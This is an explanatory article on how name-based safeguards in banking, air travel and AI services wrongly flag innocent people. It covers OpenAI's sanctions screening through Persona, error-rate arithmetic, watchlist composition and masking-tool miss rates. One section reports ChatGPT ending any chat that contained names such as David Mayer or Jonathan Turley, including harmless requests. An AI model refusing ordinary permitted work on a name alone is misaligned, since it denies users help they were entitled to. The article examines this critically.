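# Who is wrongly flagged when AI safeguards check personal names

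## How a name check produces false positives

A man named Khan tried to open an account with the video-game company Epic Games, and the sign-up filter blocked him because a Mohammad Khan appears on a United States sanctions list. Epic's chief executive apologised within hours and blamed an "overly broad filter", as Export Law Blog reported.

The filter was a name-keyed safeguard, a protective rule that acts on a person because of their name, whether someone types the name, discusses the person or registers under the name. Such rules compare names with a watchlist, which may be a government's sanctions list, a no-fly list or a company's own block list. Banks and airlines have long used them, and AI companies now do too. OpenAI screens users against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, and some chatbots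 have filters that stop them from writing particular names. Mr Khan was a namesake, someone who has the same name as a different person on the watchlist. An alert is a system's report that a name may match an entry. An alert or block that falls on anyone other than the listed person is a false positive.

AI companies publish little about how often name checks wrongly flag their own users. Most of the measurements below therefore come from older systems, mainly US border and airline screening, and from a test of the kind of sanctions check that banks run. The same arithmetic applies to an AI company's sign-up page, though the rates may differ.

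### From the list to the appeal

A name check has six parts: the list, the comparison, the threshold, the second identifier, the review and the appeal. Any of them can cause problems for an innocent person.

A name check can tell two people apart only by details that the list entry includes. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes entries that may include aliases, birth dates, nationalities, passport numbers and addresses, but not every entry has all of these. Epic's chief executive hoped to fix the filter by comparing names and billing addresses at purchase, but this would not have helped Mr Khan, because the entry for Mohammad Khan had no address. The Council of the EU's *EU Best Practices for the effective implementation of restrictive measures* (2024) warns that an entry with only a name can match many people.

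Most systems then use fuzzy matching, which compares names by degree of similarity, so that a typing error or a different spelling does not hide a listed person. Firms are under strong pressure to match loosely when they check names against sanctions lists. OpenSanctions' *More than a Technical Problem*, a post from the maintainers of an open sanctions database, contrasts these checks with merging customer records, where birth dates and ID numbers are usually available. A sanctions check may have only a name and perhaps a country, and compliance rules still require the firm to investigate partial matches.

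The comparison yields a score, and the system raises an alert if the score reaches a set threshold. *Aviation Security* (2009), a review of the passenger-screening program Secure Flight by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes the trade-off in choosing a threshold. Raising it from 85 to 95 produces fewer matches, which clears more innocent passengers but also raises the risk that a listed person boards the plane. OFAC's public search tool has a slider for the threshold, and OFAC recommends no particular setting, so two companies with the same list can properly flag different people.

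A second identifier is a fact other than the name, such as a date of birth or nationality, that helps tell two people apart. It also needs a rule for how close a match must be. Secure Flight, a program run by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), treated a passenger as a potential match if their birth date fell within a set range of the date on the watchlist record. TSA officials told GAO that a wider range would produce an unacceptable number of false positives.

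Someone then reviews the alert. According to OFAC's guidance of September 2026, the reviewer should compare the whole entry with everything known about the customer, checking, for example, whether only the surname matches or the birth date differs, and ask for a birth certificate or driver's license if necessary. If the reviewer can reasonably conclude that the match is not valid, the transaction may go ahead. OFAC does not confirm potential matches or false positives, according to the same guidance, so the company must make the judgment and bear the legal risk. A filter that blocks people at sign-up on the name alone omits both the second identifier and the review, leaving an appeal as the user's only recourse. This last step is generally called redress, a procedure through which a wrongly flagged person can have the error corrected and kept from recurring.

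In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) tested the middle of this chain on 12,200 synthetic customers, using a watchlist of 7,103 entries from the UK and EU sanctions lists. About 1,200 of the customers were listed people, many with their names respelled as a Turkish bank might record them. With a threshold of 85, fuzzy matching found 93.1% of the listed people but also flagged 1,653 of about 10,900 innocent customers. Using birth date as a second identifier, and clearing anyone whose date conflicted with the watchlist entry, cut these false positives to 298. Huyut deliberately filled the sample with namesakes and near-namesakes, so a real bank should not expect these rates, and an AI company even less so.

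Later steps can correct a false positive but not a miss, where the check fails to flag a listed person. In the test, fuzzy matching missed 83 listed people, so their cases never reached an analyst. Designers therefore have a reason to set the threshold low and let reviewers sort out the matches, but this works tolerably for innocent people only if there are reviewers and they work quickly.

### Three ways to measure the errors

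The "error rate" of a name check may mean any of three quantities. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people checked whom the system flags. The false alert share is the share of alerts that are false positives. The miss rate is the share of listed people who pass without an alert. These three figures can differ enormously for the same system.

Suppose 10 million people sign up for a service, 50 of them are on the list, and the check flags 1% of all sign-ups. That makes 100,000 alerts. At most 50 can be true, so at least 99,950 are false, which is a false alert share of at least 99.95%. The false positive rate is about 1%. The miss rate can't be determined from these figures, because the check could have caught all 50 listed people, some of them, or none.

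In general, if a system checks N innocent people and L listed people, with a false positive rate f and a miss rate m, then, counting one alert per flagged person:

false alert share = fN / (fN + (1 − m)L)

When L is tiny compared with N, the first term is far larger than the second, so the share is close to 100% almost regardless of how well the system works. The rows below show variations of the invented example, each with 10 million sign-ups.

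| Listed people among the sign-ups | People flagged | Listed people caught | False positive rate | Miss rate | False alert share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100,000 | 50 | 1.0% | 0% | 99.95% |
| 50 | 100,000 | 25 | 1.0% | 50% | 99.98% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 40 | 0.1% | 20% | 99.60% |
| 50,000 | 149,500 | 50,000 | 1.0% | 0% | 66.6% |

The share of alerts that are false barely changes if the check misses half of the listed people. It also barely changes if the check flags a tenth as many people, though that would matter a great deal to the 90,000 people spared. The share does change with the number of listed people in the population, which the software does not determine. If only 50 of the 10 million people were listed, the check would have to catch all 50 and flag no more than one innocent person in 200,000 for half of its alerts to be true.

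So a headline such as "99% of alerts are false" is weak evidence of a bad system, because a decent system also produces that result when its targets are rare. Huyut's test shows the reverse effect. About 60% of the people flagged were innocent (counting people rather than alerts, since one customer could set off as many as five). That sounds far better than 99.95%, but a tenth of the customers in the test were listed people by design. If the same matcher, with the same false positive rate of about 15%, screened 10 million sign-ups that included 50 listed people, more than 99.99% of those flagged would be innocent.

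The only relevant figure from an AI service comes from Persona, the vendor that screens OpenAI's users at sign-up. Persona reports that new match settings cut OpenAI's hit rate by over 40% during the evaluation period. If the hit rate is the share of users who set off an alert, it is very close to the false positive rate, since nearly everyone who signs up is innocent. In the example above, a 40% cut would spare 40,000 people a false alert, but false alerts would still make up 99.92% of all alerts, down from 99.95%.

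Real screening data also show the gap between the measures, though less clearly. Between December 2003 and January 2006, US agencies sent tens of thousands of possible terrorist-watchlist matches to a central screening office, and about half were for the wrong person, according to GAO's *Terrorist Watch List Screening* (2006). The agencies were checking hundreds of millions of people a year over a similar period, so GAO judged that misidentified people were probably a small fraction of everyone screened. Neither number is the error rate of the name check itself, because border officers and airlines had already cleared the easy cases by comparing birth dates and other details, and they kept no readily available count of those cases.

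Misses are even harder to count than false positives, because a listed person who goes undetected triggers no alert. GAO reported in September 2014 that the TSA lacked timely and reliable information on listed passengers whom Secure Flight had failed to identify. Testers can look for misses by planting known names in a simulated passenger list, as a TSA contractor did. In a 2009 review, GAO argued for assessing false positives and misses together, since a change that lowers one may raise the other. A company that reports fewer false positives without reporting its misses may simply have raised its threshold for a match.

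### Rate, share and cost

These totals don't show who the flagged people are. Suppose one million of the 10 million users in the example belong to a community in which many people share a few names. If the 99,950 false positives are spread evenly, about 1% of that community is wrongly flagged, the same as for everyone else. If 80,000 of them fall on that community, its false positive rate is 8% and the rate for the other users is about 0.2%. The false alert share is 99.95% in both cases.

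Claims about unfairness in name checks tend to mix three separate questions: which group is flagged at a higher rate per person, which group makes up most of the people flagged, and which group is harmed most by each flag.

The false positive rate per person is an innocent individual's chance of being wrongly flagged. Dividing one group's rate by another's gives the disparity ratio between them. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) models a city with two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people each. The surveillance system in the model flags anyone who matches enough suspicious attributes, such as places visited, rather than comparing names. It wrongly flags about 1.4% of people (1,400) in the lightly watched neighbourhood and 32.3% (32,300) in the heavily watched one. The disparity ratio is about 23, and because the neighbourhoods are the same size,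 the heavily watched one also produces nearly all of the false alerts.

When groups differ in size, the group with the highest rate of false alerts may not account for most of them. When Pollanen applied the model to US census data with a strict threshold, a subgroup of 2% of the population accounted for 17% of the false alerts. Its members were falsely flagged at about ten times the rate of everyone else, but 83% of the false alerts still involved other people. An AI company that looked only at complaints could correctly report that most came from the majority and miss the tenfold difference. It could also wrongly conclude that a large group is flagged at a higher rate, when that group files most of the complaints only because it is large.

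In Pollanen's census data, the groups' contributions diverged more as the threshold rose. A higher threshold can reduce errors overall while leaving the remaining errors less evenly distributed among groups. Whether this happens in name matching depends on how similarity scores treat different names, which cannot be determined from a model of accumulated attributes.

The harm from a flag varies at least as much as the rate of flags. In 2006 the director of the US screening office told GAO that answering a police officer's query about a possible match took about five minutes on average, while a traveller at the border could spend several hours in secondary inspection, and some people missed flights. A flag may also harm people other than the one whose name matched. In *Account blocked by shopify for wrong name credentials*, a post on Shopify's help forum, Muhammad154 wrote that the company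 had locked a whole shop out of its account because one employee had registered under an everyday form of his name that resembled a sanctions entry. Without access, the shop could not correct the name. This is only one side of one dispute, but a block that stops a user from supplying the missing detail is clearly worse than one that prompts for it. The same alert will do more harm to someone who has no passport to send or doesn't speak the language well enough to argue their case.

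### Namesakes and people wrongly listed

The measures above do not count innocent people whom the government put on a watchlist by mistake. In 2006, GAO distinguished these "mistakenly listed persons" from misidentified persons, who resemble someone on the list. Only the misidentified are victims of a matching error. When a system flags a mistakenly listed person, the matching has worked as intended, and the flag counts as a true match in the statistics.

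A person listed by mistake needs the keeper of the list to delete the entry. Deletion isn't a remedy for a namesake, because the entry belongs to someone else. The same name will set off the same alert next time unless someone records that this particular traveller or customer is a different person. US border officials create an override record for this purpose, and the TSA keeps a Cleared List. The EU's guidance also has separate procedures for claims of mistaken identity and for de-listing, and OFAC handles property frozen through mistaken identity by a release procedure instead of a licence.

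Matching errors can be hard to tell apart from errors in the list itself. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) mentions cases in which an innocent traveller's details had ended up in a suspect's record. To the traveller this looks like a matching error, but a better matching algorithm would only flag them more reliably, because the mistake is in the record. The report itself at one point describes people who stayed on the list too long as "misidentified".

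Its figures show why the two need separate counts. Between December 2021 and September 2023, 289 redress inquiries from US citizens, nationals and permanent residents concerned the terrorist watchlist. In 171 cases the person's status did not change, and in 9 the government moved the person to a less restrictive part of the list. It removed 88 people from the list, some of whom may have belonged there at first. Only 21 inquiries came from namesakes or other misidentified people. The count covers only people who applied through the travel redress program, so it does not show that matching errors are rare. In 2006, by contrast, GAO found that most redress queries came from misidentified people.

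A namesake can even fare worse than the person on the list. Under EU sanctions, a listed person may apply for access to frozen money to cover basic needs. Someone who only matches the entry may have no account to draw on if a bank turns them away while the authorities investigate. The Council of the EU gives the example of a refugee who needs an account to receive welfare payments. It advises banks to open the account and, until the authorities have established who the person is, to treat the money in it as frozen and let them seek the same permissions as a listed person.

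## Where AI services check names

AI services check names in two places. Access checks screen people who sign up for an account or apply for a restricted model, and can wrongly flag only those people. Output filters stop a conversation when a certain name appears in it, so they can cut off anyone who types that name, including users with no connection to the person it belongs to.

### Screening at sign-up

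OpenAI's check of new users is unusually well documented, mainly because its vendor, Persona, advertises it to other customers. Jake Brill, who leads product for OpenAI's integrity team, told Persona that he wanted to keep bad actors out without making it hard to sign up. Asking everyone for a government ID seemed excessive to OpenAI, so it chose sanctions screening, which runs in the background and takes about 18 milliseconds. OpenAI can follow a match with further identity checks or a manual review.

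Brill wanted control over what counts as a match, which depends heavily on settings that users never see. He asked whether the system should require the exact name or accept part of it, which parts of a birth date have to agree, and what should happen when the name and place match but there is no date of birth. The case study does not include OpenAI's answers. A partial-name rule flags a listed person who leaves out a middle name, but it also flags everyone else who shares the remaining names. Requiring a full birth date clears most namesakes, but one wrong digit can then cause the system to miss a listed person.

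People who share a listed name are especially hard to clear when the entry has no birth date. Byrne (2026), in *The Other Sean Byrne Doesn't Exist*, describes how Apple refused him access to App Store Connect, its service for app developers, because his details "fully" matched a restricted party on a government list. The entry that he believes caused the match has only his name and an address in County Sligo, Ireland. The entry probably doesn't describe a real person, since US prosecutors later called the name an alias used by people at an aircraft-parts firm. Apple already had Byrne's passport, and he also sent his driver's license, but without a birth date in the entry, Apple had little except the address to tell him apart from the listed party. Nasdaq and the shipping company DHL found similar matches and cleared him after he sent more documents.

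A check based on name, birth date and country would have the same difficulty with an Irish Sean Byrne as App Store Connect, which is not an AI service. The name and country could match, and there would be no birth date to tell the two men apart. OFAC recommends that a company first establish which list a match comes from, because different lists carry different prohibitions. Byrne's namesake, for example, is on an export-control list, which restricts what companies may ship to him. A service that screens against many sanctions and warning lists has to check the source of a match often.

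Persona's headline result, the cut of more than 40% in OpenAI's hit rate, is based on a count of matches. Persona does not report checking which matches were correct, so the figure does not measure the change in false positives. A shorter version of the case study, Persona's *OpenAI automatically screens millions of users globally each month with zero friction*, presents the cut as more completed sign-ups and less manual work. OpenAI could have reached the same figure by requiring birth dates to match, which mainly clears people who only share a name with someone listed, or by requiring exact name matches, which also clears listed people who spell their names differently.

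Persona also advertises that OpenAI screens 99% of users automatically. That figure measures how much of the screening runs without staff, not how accurately it matches names.

Neither version of the case study gives an error rate by nationality, language or any other grouping, and the relative gap between groups can widen even when total false positives fall. In the invented service with 10 million sign-ups, a community of one million people receives 80,000 of the 99,950 false positives. If new settings removed 25,000 false positives inside the community and 15,000 outside it, the community's false positive rate would fall from 8% to 5.5%, and the rate for everyone else would fall from about 0.22% to 0.055%. The disparity ratio would still rise from 36 to 100.

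### What the exposed Persona code showed

In February 2026, much stronger claims began to circulate about what Persona does with OpenAI users' data. Three security researchers, known as vmfunc, MDL and Dziurwa, had found 2,456 of Persona's source files on a publicly accessible test site. The files included code for running 269 kinds of check, comparing selfies with pictures of politicians, and filing suspicious-activity reports with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau. Public certificate records also showed that a server named openai-watchlistdb had existed since November 2023.

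Persona admitted the exposure, and anyone can look up the certificates. There is much weaker evidence that Persona passed OpenAI users' data to the US government. That allegation, repeated in DL News' *OpenAI KYC provider accused of sharing users' crypto addresses with federal agencies*, rested on code that lets an operator file reports, and DL News cited no record of a transfer. Persona sells many features to many customers from one body of code, so finding a feature there does not show that OpenAI uses it.

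*Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026) gives Persona's account of the exposure. Harris, the company's director of security, conceded that Persona had no clear policy on publishing readable source code on test sites. But Harris said that the site held no customer data and that browsers already download the same code in a less readable form. Persona took the site down 24 minutes after its security team learned of the researchers' post. The company later added that no customer uses all 269 checks, as Malwarebytes reported in *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026).

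In *the watchers, pt. 2*, vmfunc (2026) published emails in which Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, answered questions about OpenAI. Song wrote that openai-watchlistdb is a separate copy of Persona's watchlist product that compares a user's name, birth date and country with public sanctions and warning lists, stores none of the data, and has no code for comparing faces. He also denied that any OpenAI data goes to FinCEN through Persona. vmfunc classed all of this as Persona's word because an outsider cannot inspect the service. Still, Song's claim about face comparison is specific enough that an audit or another leak could disprove it.

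The emails leave it unclear how many lists OpenAI checks. Song described the lists as "OFAC/SDN", the main US sanctions list, and vmfunc took this to mean that OpenAI checks no others. The case study advertises more than 100 lists. Each additional list can add names that an innocent user might resemble, so the number of false positives could be quite different depending on which lists OpenAI checks.

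Song also said that Persona returns possible matches but does not review them for customers, so OpenAI is responsible for deciding what happens to a flagged user. He advised against automating every decision, especially refusals.

Song said that across Persona's customers, more than 99% of hits on watchlists and lists of politicians are false, and the top 20 watchlist entries cause more than 40% of all false positives. Such figures are rare in this industry. vmfunc called the 99% figure a false positive rate and took it as a sign of a broken system. But it is the share of hits that are false, not the share of unlisted people who are flagged, so it is weak evidence that the system is broken.

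The concentration of matches on 20 entries is better evidence of who is wrongly flagged. Song took it to mean that matches fall on a small number of people, but a single entry with a common name could affect thousands. Song acknowledged that the same person often gets flagged at every organisation they sign up with.

Neither figure comes from OpenAI. Song's totals include financial companies, and OpenAI does not screen for politicians. But if OpenAI's alerts are similarly concentrated, it could avoid flagging many innocent users by writing better rules for a few dozen entries.

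### Identity checks for restricted models

Companies ask for more information when someone wants a model or feature that they consider open to abuse. Biometric Update reported that OpenAI introduced a government ID check in April 2025 for organisations that wanted its advanced models, and that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. In February 2026, OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security researchers fuller use of its models for hacking-related work. The program began with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

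Individual applicants go through a government ID check and "know-your-customer" checks, again supplied by Persona, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Banks normally compare names with sanctions lists in such checks. It is unclear whether OpenAI's checks do this, but its terms for organisations, the *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, forbid assistance to sanctioned entities. The terms also cover customers who reach the program through Amazon's cloud service.

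A rejected applicant may never learn why. OpenAI says on its help page for the program, now called Daybreak, that support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. Many possible reasons for rejection are unrelated to names, such as being under 18, living in an unsupported region or lacking the right kind of security key.

In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, an applicant described being refused after passing Persona's check. The refusal message said that either OpenAI couldn't verify the person's identity or the account was ineligible. Support staff said they couldn't find out what was wrong. The applicant suspected a bug, and nothing in the post points to the name as the cause. OpenAI has admitted to at least one fault in its verification process, after which it removed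 some people's access and told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval. But an applicant refused because of a watchlist match could well get the same vague message and would not know which document might resolve the problem.

Other AI companies collect identity details too. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes ID checks through Persona for certain uses. The checks used in appeals apply only to a small set of flagged accounts, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

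Meta asks people who want to download its Llama models to fill in a form, *Request Access to Llama Models*, which requires a legal first and last name, a full date of birth, a country and an organisation. Meta tells applicants to avoid special characters and warns that they may not get access if they ignore the instructions. It does not explain on the form what it compares these details with. Even without a watchlist, the form could cause trouble for some people. Someone with a single legal name has nothing to put in one of the two required boxes, and someone whose legal name has an accent or an apostrophe may be unable to enter it accurately without using special characters.

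### The names that ChatGPT would not write

In late 2024, users noticed that whenever the name David Mayer came up, ChatGPT displayed the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that this happened wherever the name appeared in a prompt, even in the middle of a long conversation about something else. Users soon found other names that had the same effect.

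The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that OpenAI did not respond to a request for an explanation. The article quotes ChatGPT's own explanation, "privacy concerns" and incomplete data, but this is a chatbot's guess about its own filters, not a statement from OpenAI. The reasons below come mostly from Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*, and some are speculation.

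| Blocked name | Probable subject of the block | Known or likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | An Australian mayor | He threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation over false statements from ChatGPT |
| Jonathan Turley | A US law professor | He complained that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him |
| Guido Scorza | An Italian data protection expert | He wrote about using EU privacy law to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted |
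| David Mayer | Possibly an American theatre historian living in the UK | Terrorist watchlists had confused him with an ISIS member who used the name |
| Jonathan Zittrain | A Harvard law professor | None known |
| David Faber | Unknown | None known, though a privacy request is possible |

The evidence that a name was blocked for legal reasons is strongest for Hood. A Techdirt reader had noticed the block on his name about a year and a half earlier, roughly a month after he threatened to sue. Turley had a similar grievance, since ChatGPT had supported its false accusation against him with a nonexistent newspaper article. But he told 404 Media that he had not sued OpenAI and that the company had never contacted him. According to Techdirt, Zittrain had neither threatened to sue nor asked for a block.

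404 Media also tested whether OpenAI had blocked people named in *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against the company, which cited work by both Turley and Zittrain. ChatGPT answered normally when given the names of other writers whose work the newspaper had cited.

Mayer's case may involve two errors. If Techdirt has identified the right man, he was first confused with someone on terrorist watchlists who used his name as an alias. Then a filter, perhaps meant to protect him or derived from the same alias, blocked his name for everyone. Others thought the block concerned David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family. The disagreement over which David Mayer was meant shows the weakness of a filter that acts on a name alone.

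OpenAI removed the block on Mayer within days. Techdirt found it gone on the Monday after the story spread, and The Independent reported on the Tuesday that the other five names still caused the error.

A sign-up form can ask for a date of birth, but ordinary text rarely includes one, so this kind of filter can check only the name. A David Faber who wanted help with his CV would have got the same error as someone who asked about the David Faber OpenAI had in mind. The filter also affected people with other names. TechRound reported that users had trouble with unrelated tasks when their text contained a blocked name. A teacher with a Brian Hood in the class could have lost a conversation about seating plans, and a student could not have discussed Zittrain's books about the internet.

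This makes the filter's errors hard to count. A sign-up check either flags an innocent person or doesn't, but in a chat it is more natural to count conversations, and one user may have hundreds. A blocked conversation about another David Mayer is clearly a false positive, but a blocked harmless question about the intended Jonathan Turley is harder to count, because the filter matched the right person and still blocked something that could not harm him. With a rare surname such as Zittrain, most blocked conversations are probably of this second type, whereas many of those blocked for David Mayer could be about namesakes.

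Techdirt considers such blocks a cheap way to avoid nuisance legal threats, and argues that users who publish false output without checking it should be held responsible. Even then, Turley's reputation could suffer among people who read the accusation but never published it. But blocking his name also removed every accurate answer about him. A filter that looked for the false accusation together with the name would spare most namesakes, though it would need to recognise the accusation in many wordings.

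### The names that masking tools miss

Masking tools find names in a text and remove them, for example before a company stores or shares its customers' messages. If a tool misses a name, it harms an innocent person by leaving them unprotected, whereas in sanctions screening the harm to innocent people comes from false positives.

*Behind the Mask* (Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, 2022) tested three of these tools: Amazon's Comprehend, Google's Data Loss Prevention and Microsoft's open-source Presidio. The researchers inserted thousands of names into 32 sentences from real customer-service conversations and counted how often each tool missed the name. The names came from US mortgage applications, New York City birth records and the membership of Congress. For the mortgage and birth records, the researchers linked a name to an ethnic group only if more than 75% of the people with that name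 belonged to the group, according to those people or their mothers.

The figures below are the percentages of names that each tool missed.

| Names tested | Group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less common first names from mortgage records | Asian and Pacific Islander | 38.2 | 51.2 | 29.2 |
| Less common first names from mortgage records | White | 25.3 | 18.6 | 25.8 |
| First names of New York children | Black | 28.9 | 56.3 | 32.6 |
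| First names of New York children | White | 26.9 | 29.2 | 25.9 |
| Full names of members of Congress | Asian and Pacific Islander | 23.0 | 12.1 | 11.7 |
| Full names of members of Congress | White or other | 12.1 | 6.7 | 7.7 |

In the mortgage records, Google's tool missed Asian and Pacific Islander names 2.75 times as often as white names. The researchers had chosen names that were about equally common in both groups, so rarity does not explain the difference. They measured such gaps by averaging how far each group's miss rate was from the overall rate. Google's overall miss rate on these names was 28.6%. Its rate was 22.6 percentage points higher for Asian and Pacific Islander names and 10.0 points lower for white names, an average difference of 16.3 points and the widest gap in the study. Microsoft's gap on the same names was smaller and not statistically significant.

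No group's names were missed most often in every test. In a separate set of more common names from mortgage data, Amazon's tool missed Black names least often and Hispanic names most often, while Google's missed white names most often. That set contained only 20 Black names, so its result for them is less reliable than the New York result, where Google's tool missed 62.8% of the names typical of Black girls.

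Part of the problem was that some names look like ordinary words. The tools missed 42% of first names that had another meaning in English, compared with 24% of the rest. Among the names they missed most were Man, My, In, Do and So, all linked to Asian and Pacific Islander people in the mortgage data. The tools did best on names of six or seven letters and worse on shorter ones. But length did not fully explain the gap, since they missed Asian and Pacific Islander names more often than white and Hispanic names of the same length, at almost every length. They also missed Blessing, a name linked to Black people, far more often than Joy, which has a similar meaning. Mansfield and colleagues did not offer a cause, because the commercial vendors had given no details of their training data.

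The percentages describe the products of 2022 and may not hold for current ones. They also come from tests on English sentences, mostly with first names alone, which are harder to recognise than full names. With the full names of members of Congress, the overall miss rates fell to between 7% and 13%. Amazon's tool still missed the names of Asian and Pacific Islander members nearly twice as often as those of white members, although the test included only 16 people from the first group.

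## Whose names are on the lists

A name check can flag only people whose names resemble a name on its watchlist. If a list held only Icelandic names, nearly all of its false positives would be Icelanders and people of Icelandic descent, however good the software was. The names on the list therefore determine which groups are wrongly flagged more often. The size of the disparity also depends on how many innocent people share those names. The names that ChatGPT would not write were mostly English-language ones, so its filter affected people such as other Brian Hoods and David Fabers, whereas government lists mostly affect other groups.

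### One person, many names

Each person's entry on the *United Nations Security Council Consolidated List* (2026) has four fields for the parts of a name, because naming customs differ, and another for the name in its original script. Other fields hold birth dates, birthplaces, nationality, passport and identity-card numbers, addresses and aliases. The Security Council divides aliases into "good quality" ones, which should be enough to identify the person, and "low quality" ones, which probably are not. An entry shows "na" for anything the responsible committee has been unable to find out.

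A single entry can add many names to a list. The UN entry for Abdelrahman Mouhamad Zafir al Dabidi al Jahani, a Saudi commander in a jihadist group, has 15 aliases. Most respell the last part of his name as al-Juhni, al-Jahni, al-Juhani or Aljahani. Spellings often vary like this when names are transliterated from one script to another. Arabic script leaves out many vowels, as OpenSanctions explains, so anyone writing an Arabic name in Latin letters has to supply them, and two clerks may choose differently. The entry for a Libyan explosives trainer gives seven spellings of one nom de guerre, Hamza al-Darnawi.

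AI Analytics' *OFAC Specially Designated Nationals (SDN)*, a copy of the main US sanctions list, has about 19,680 entries and 30,478 aliases. A check against the whole list therefore compares each user's name with about 50,000 names, or roughly 2.5 per entry. Some of these names belong to companies.

An alias that is a different and more common name adds false positives by bringing in a new group of namesakes. A respelling of a rare name adds few, because fuzzy matching would have caught most of the same people anyway. The UN lists an Egyptian man as Abd Allah Mohamed Ragab Abdel Rahman, a four-part name that few others can have. But one of his aliases is Ahmad Hasan, which combines two very common names, and the UN classes it as good quality. The aliases of a Mauritanian man born in "approximately 1981" include Mohamed Salem, which the UN labels low quality. That label helps innocent people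 named Mohamed Salem only if the company doing the check keeps it when loading the list.

An alias can also shift false matches from one naming culture to another. Byrne recalls that in 2006 the TV program *60 Minutes* brought together twelve American men named Robert Johnson who all had trouble boarding flights. Their name was a known alias of a man convicted of plotting to bomb a Hindu temple and a cinema in Toronto, and airline staff had no birth date to distinguish them from him.

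### Name origins on the sanctions lists

The most detailed count by name origin is *The Mohammad Bias*, an analysis by Castellum.AI, which sells watchlist data. It covers about 18,500 people on the US, UN, EU, UK, Swiss and Canadian lists as of February 22, 2023. Mohammad, in all its spellings, was the most common name, at 4% of the total, and Ali was another 1.3%. But most of the names were Slavic, because governments had sanctioned so many Russians after the invasion of Ukraine a year earlier.

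| List, February 2023 | Share named Mohammad | Slavic names |
|---|---|---|
| All six together | 4% | The majority |
| UN | 9% | No Alexander or Vladimir at all |
| Main US list | 4% (255 listings) | Alexander is second, with 104 listings |
| Canada's own list | Under 2% | The top names are Slavic |

Castellum.AI classified 51% of the people on the UN list as having Muslim names, and attributes this to the UN's choice of targets. Ten of the UN's 14 sanctions programs concerned Muslim-majority countries, while Russia, as a permanent member of the Security Council, can block sanctions on Russians. The UN list had only 684 people in March 2025, but according to OpenSanctions' *Consolidated Sanctions*, virtually all other sanctions lists build on it. A company that screens against 100 lists may therefore be checking the same few hundred UN names dozens of times.

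The number of lists is a poor guide to the number of people on them, because the same person can appear on more than one. Huyut found that 7,103 entries on the UK and EU lists described only 5,296 people. The repeated entries still matter for matching, since each list may spell a name differently.

Mohammad is one of the most common names in the world and would rank high even on a list of men chosen at random, so these percentages do not show that governments single out people with that name. Castellum.AI also sorted names using public name databases, which can suggest a name's origin but not its owner's beliefs.

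Castellum.AI's count is nearly four years old, and new US listings have since shifted away from Russians. *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank, reports that the US sanctioned about 1,500 Russian persons a year between 2022 and 2024, a term that includes companies. The Slavic share of the US list therefore probably kept rising for almost two years after the count. But of the 1,322 persons the Trump administration added in 2025, only 74 were Russian, while 215 were Chinese and 155 Iranian. Chinese, Iranian and Mexican persons together made up about 39% of the additions, which implies that roughly 145 were Mexican.

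But older entries mostly stay on the list. By the end of June 2026, the administration had removed only 78 Russia-related listings, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026). People with Russian names could therefore still be mistaken for thousands of listed people, while the risk is growing for people with Chinese, Iranian, Spanish and Arabic names. In mid-January 2026, OpenSanctions showed 11 people among the latest additions to the US list. Eight had ties to Yemen or Syria, including three with the first name Ahmad, and one of the 11 was Russian. This sample is far too small to measure a trend, but it shows that one round of listings can add several similar names.

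A company's choice of lists matters as much as whom governments add to them. In November 2026, OpenSanctions' collection held records of 42,732 people from 96 lists. Pakistan's list of proscribed persons had 5,189 entries, and a Russian list of sanctioned US citizens had 2,140. A company that screened against the Russian list would flag namesakes of the Americans on it. Few Western companies have a reason to use that list, but it is unclear which lists OpenAI uses, and therefore whose namesakes it is likely to flag.

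### The US terrorist watchlist

The US terrorist watchlist is much larger than any sanctions list. GAO put it at about 1.1 million people in August 2024, of whom fewer than 6,000, or about half a percent, were US citizens or permanent residents. CBS News' *U.S. terrorist watchlist grows to 2 million people* gave a higher estimate in 2023, based on court records, government documents and interviews. GAO's figure is more recent and comes from an official audit, so it is probably the better estimate.

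Few Americans are on the list, but Americans can still be wrongly flagged because a US citizen can share a name with a listed person who has never been to the United States.

The FBI keeps the contents of its watchlist secret, and the evidence on the ethnicity or religion of the people listed comes mainly from a leak. A Swiss hacker found a 2019 copy that a regional airline had accidentally put on the public internet, and gave it to the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), a Muslim civil rights group that campaigns against the watchlist. Papers, Please! (2023) reports that CAIR had statistical experts examine about 1.5 million entries and concluded that more than 98% identified Muslims. The 50 most common names were all Muslim. More than 350,000 entries, nearly a quarter, contained some spelling of Mohamed, Ali or Mahmoud.

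This is strong evidence of a lopsided list, but the 98% figure should be interpreted carefully. Al Jazeera's *‘Reeks of profiling’* describes it as the share of names "of Muslim origin", which is a safer claim, since a name doesn't prove a religion. The leaked files also covered only two parts of the larger watchlist: the no-fly list and the selectee list, which marks travellers for extra screening. The rest of the watchlist could have a different make-up.

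One person can have several entries. The two leaked parts had more entries in 2019 than the entire watchlist had people in 2024, so many of the entries were probably aliases or respellings. This inflates the share of any group whose names can be spelled many ways in the Latin alphabet. For example, if 90% of the people in the files had Muslim names and six entries each, and everyone else had one entry, Muslim names would make up 98% of the entries.

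This inflation is a flaw when the figure is used to judge whom the government puts on the list, but it matters much less for judging who gets flagged by mistake. The software compares travellers with every spelling on the list, and each spelling can set off an alert.

### Entries with little but a name

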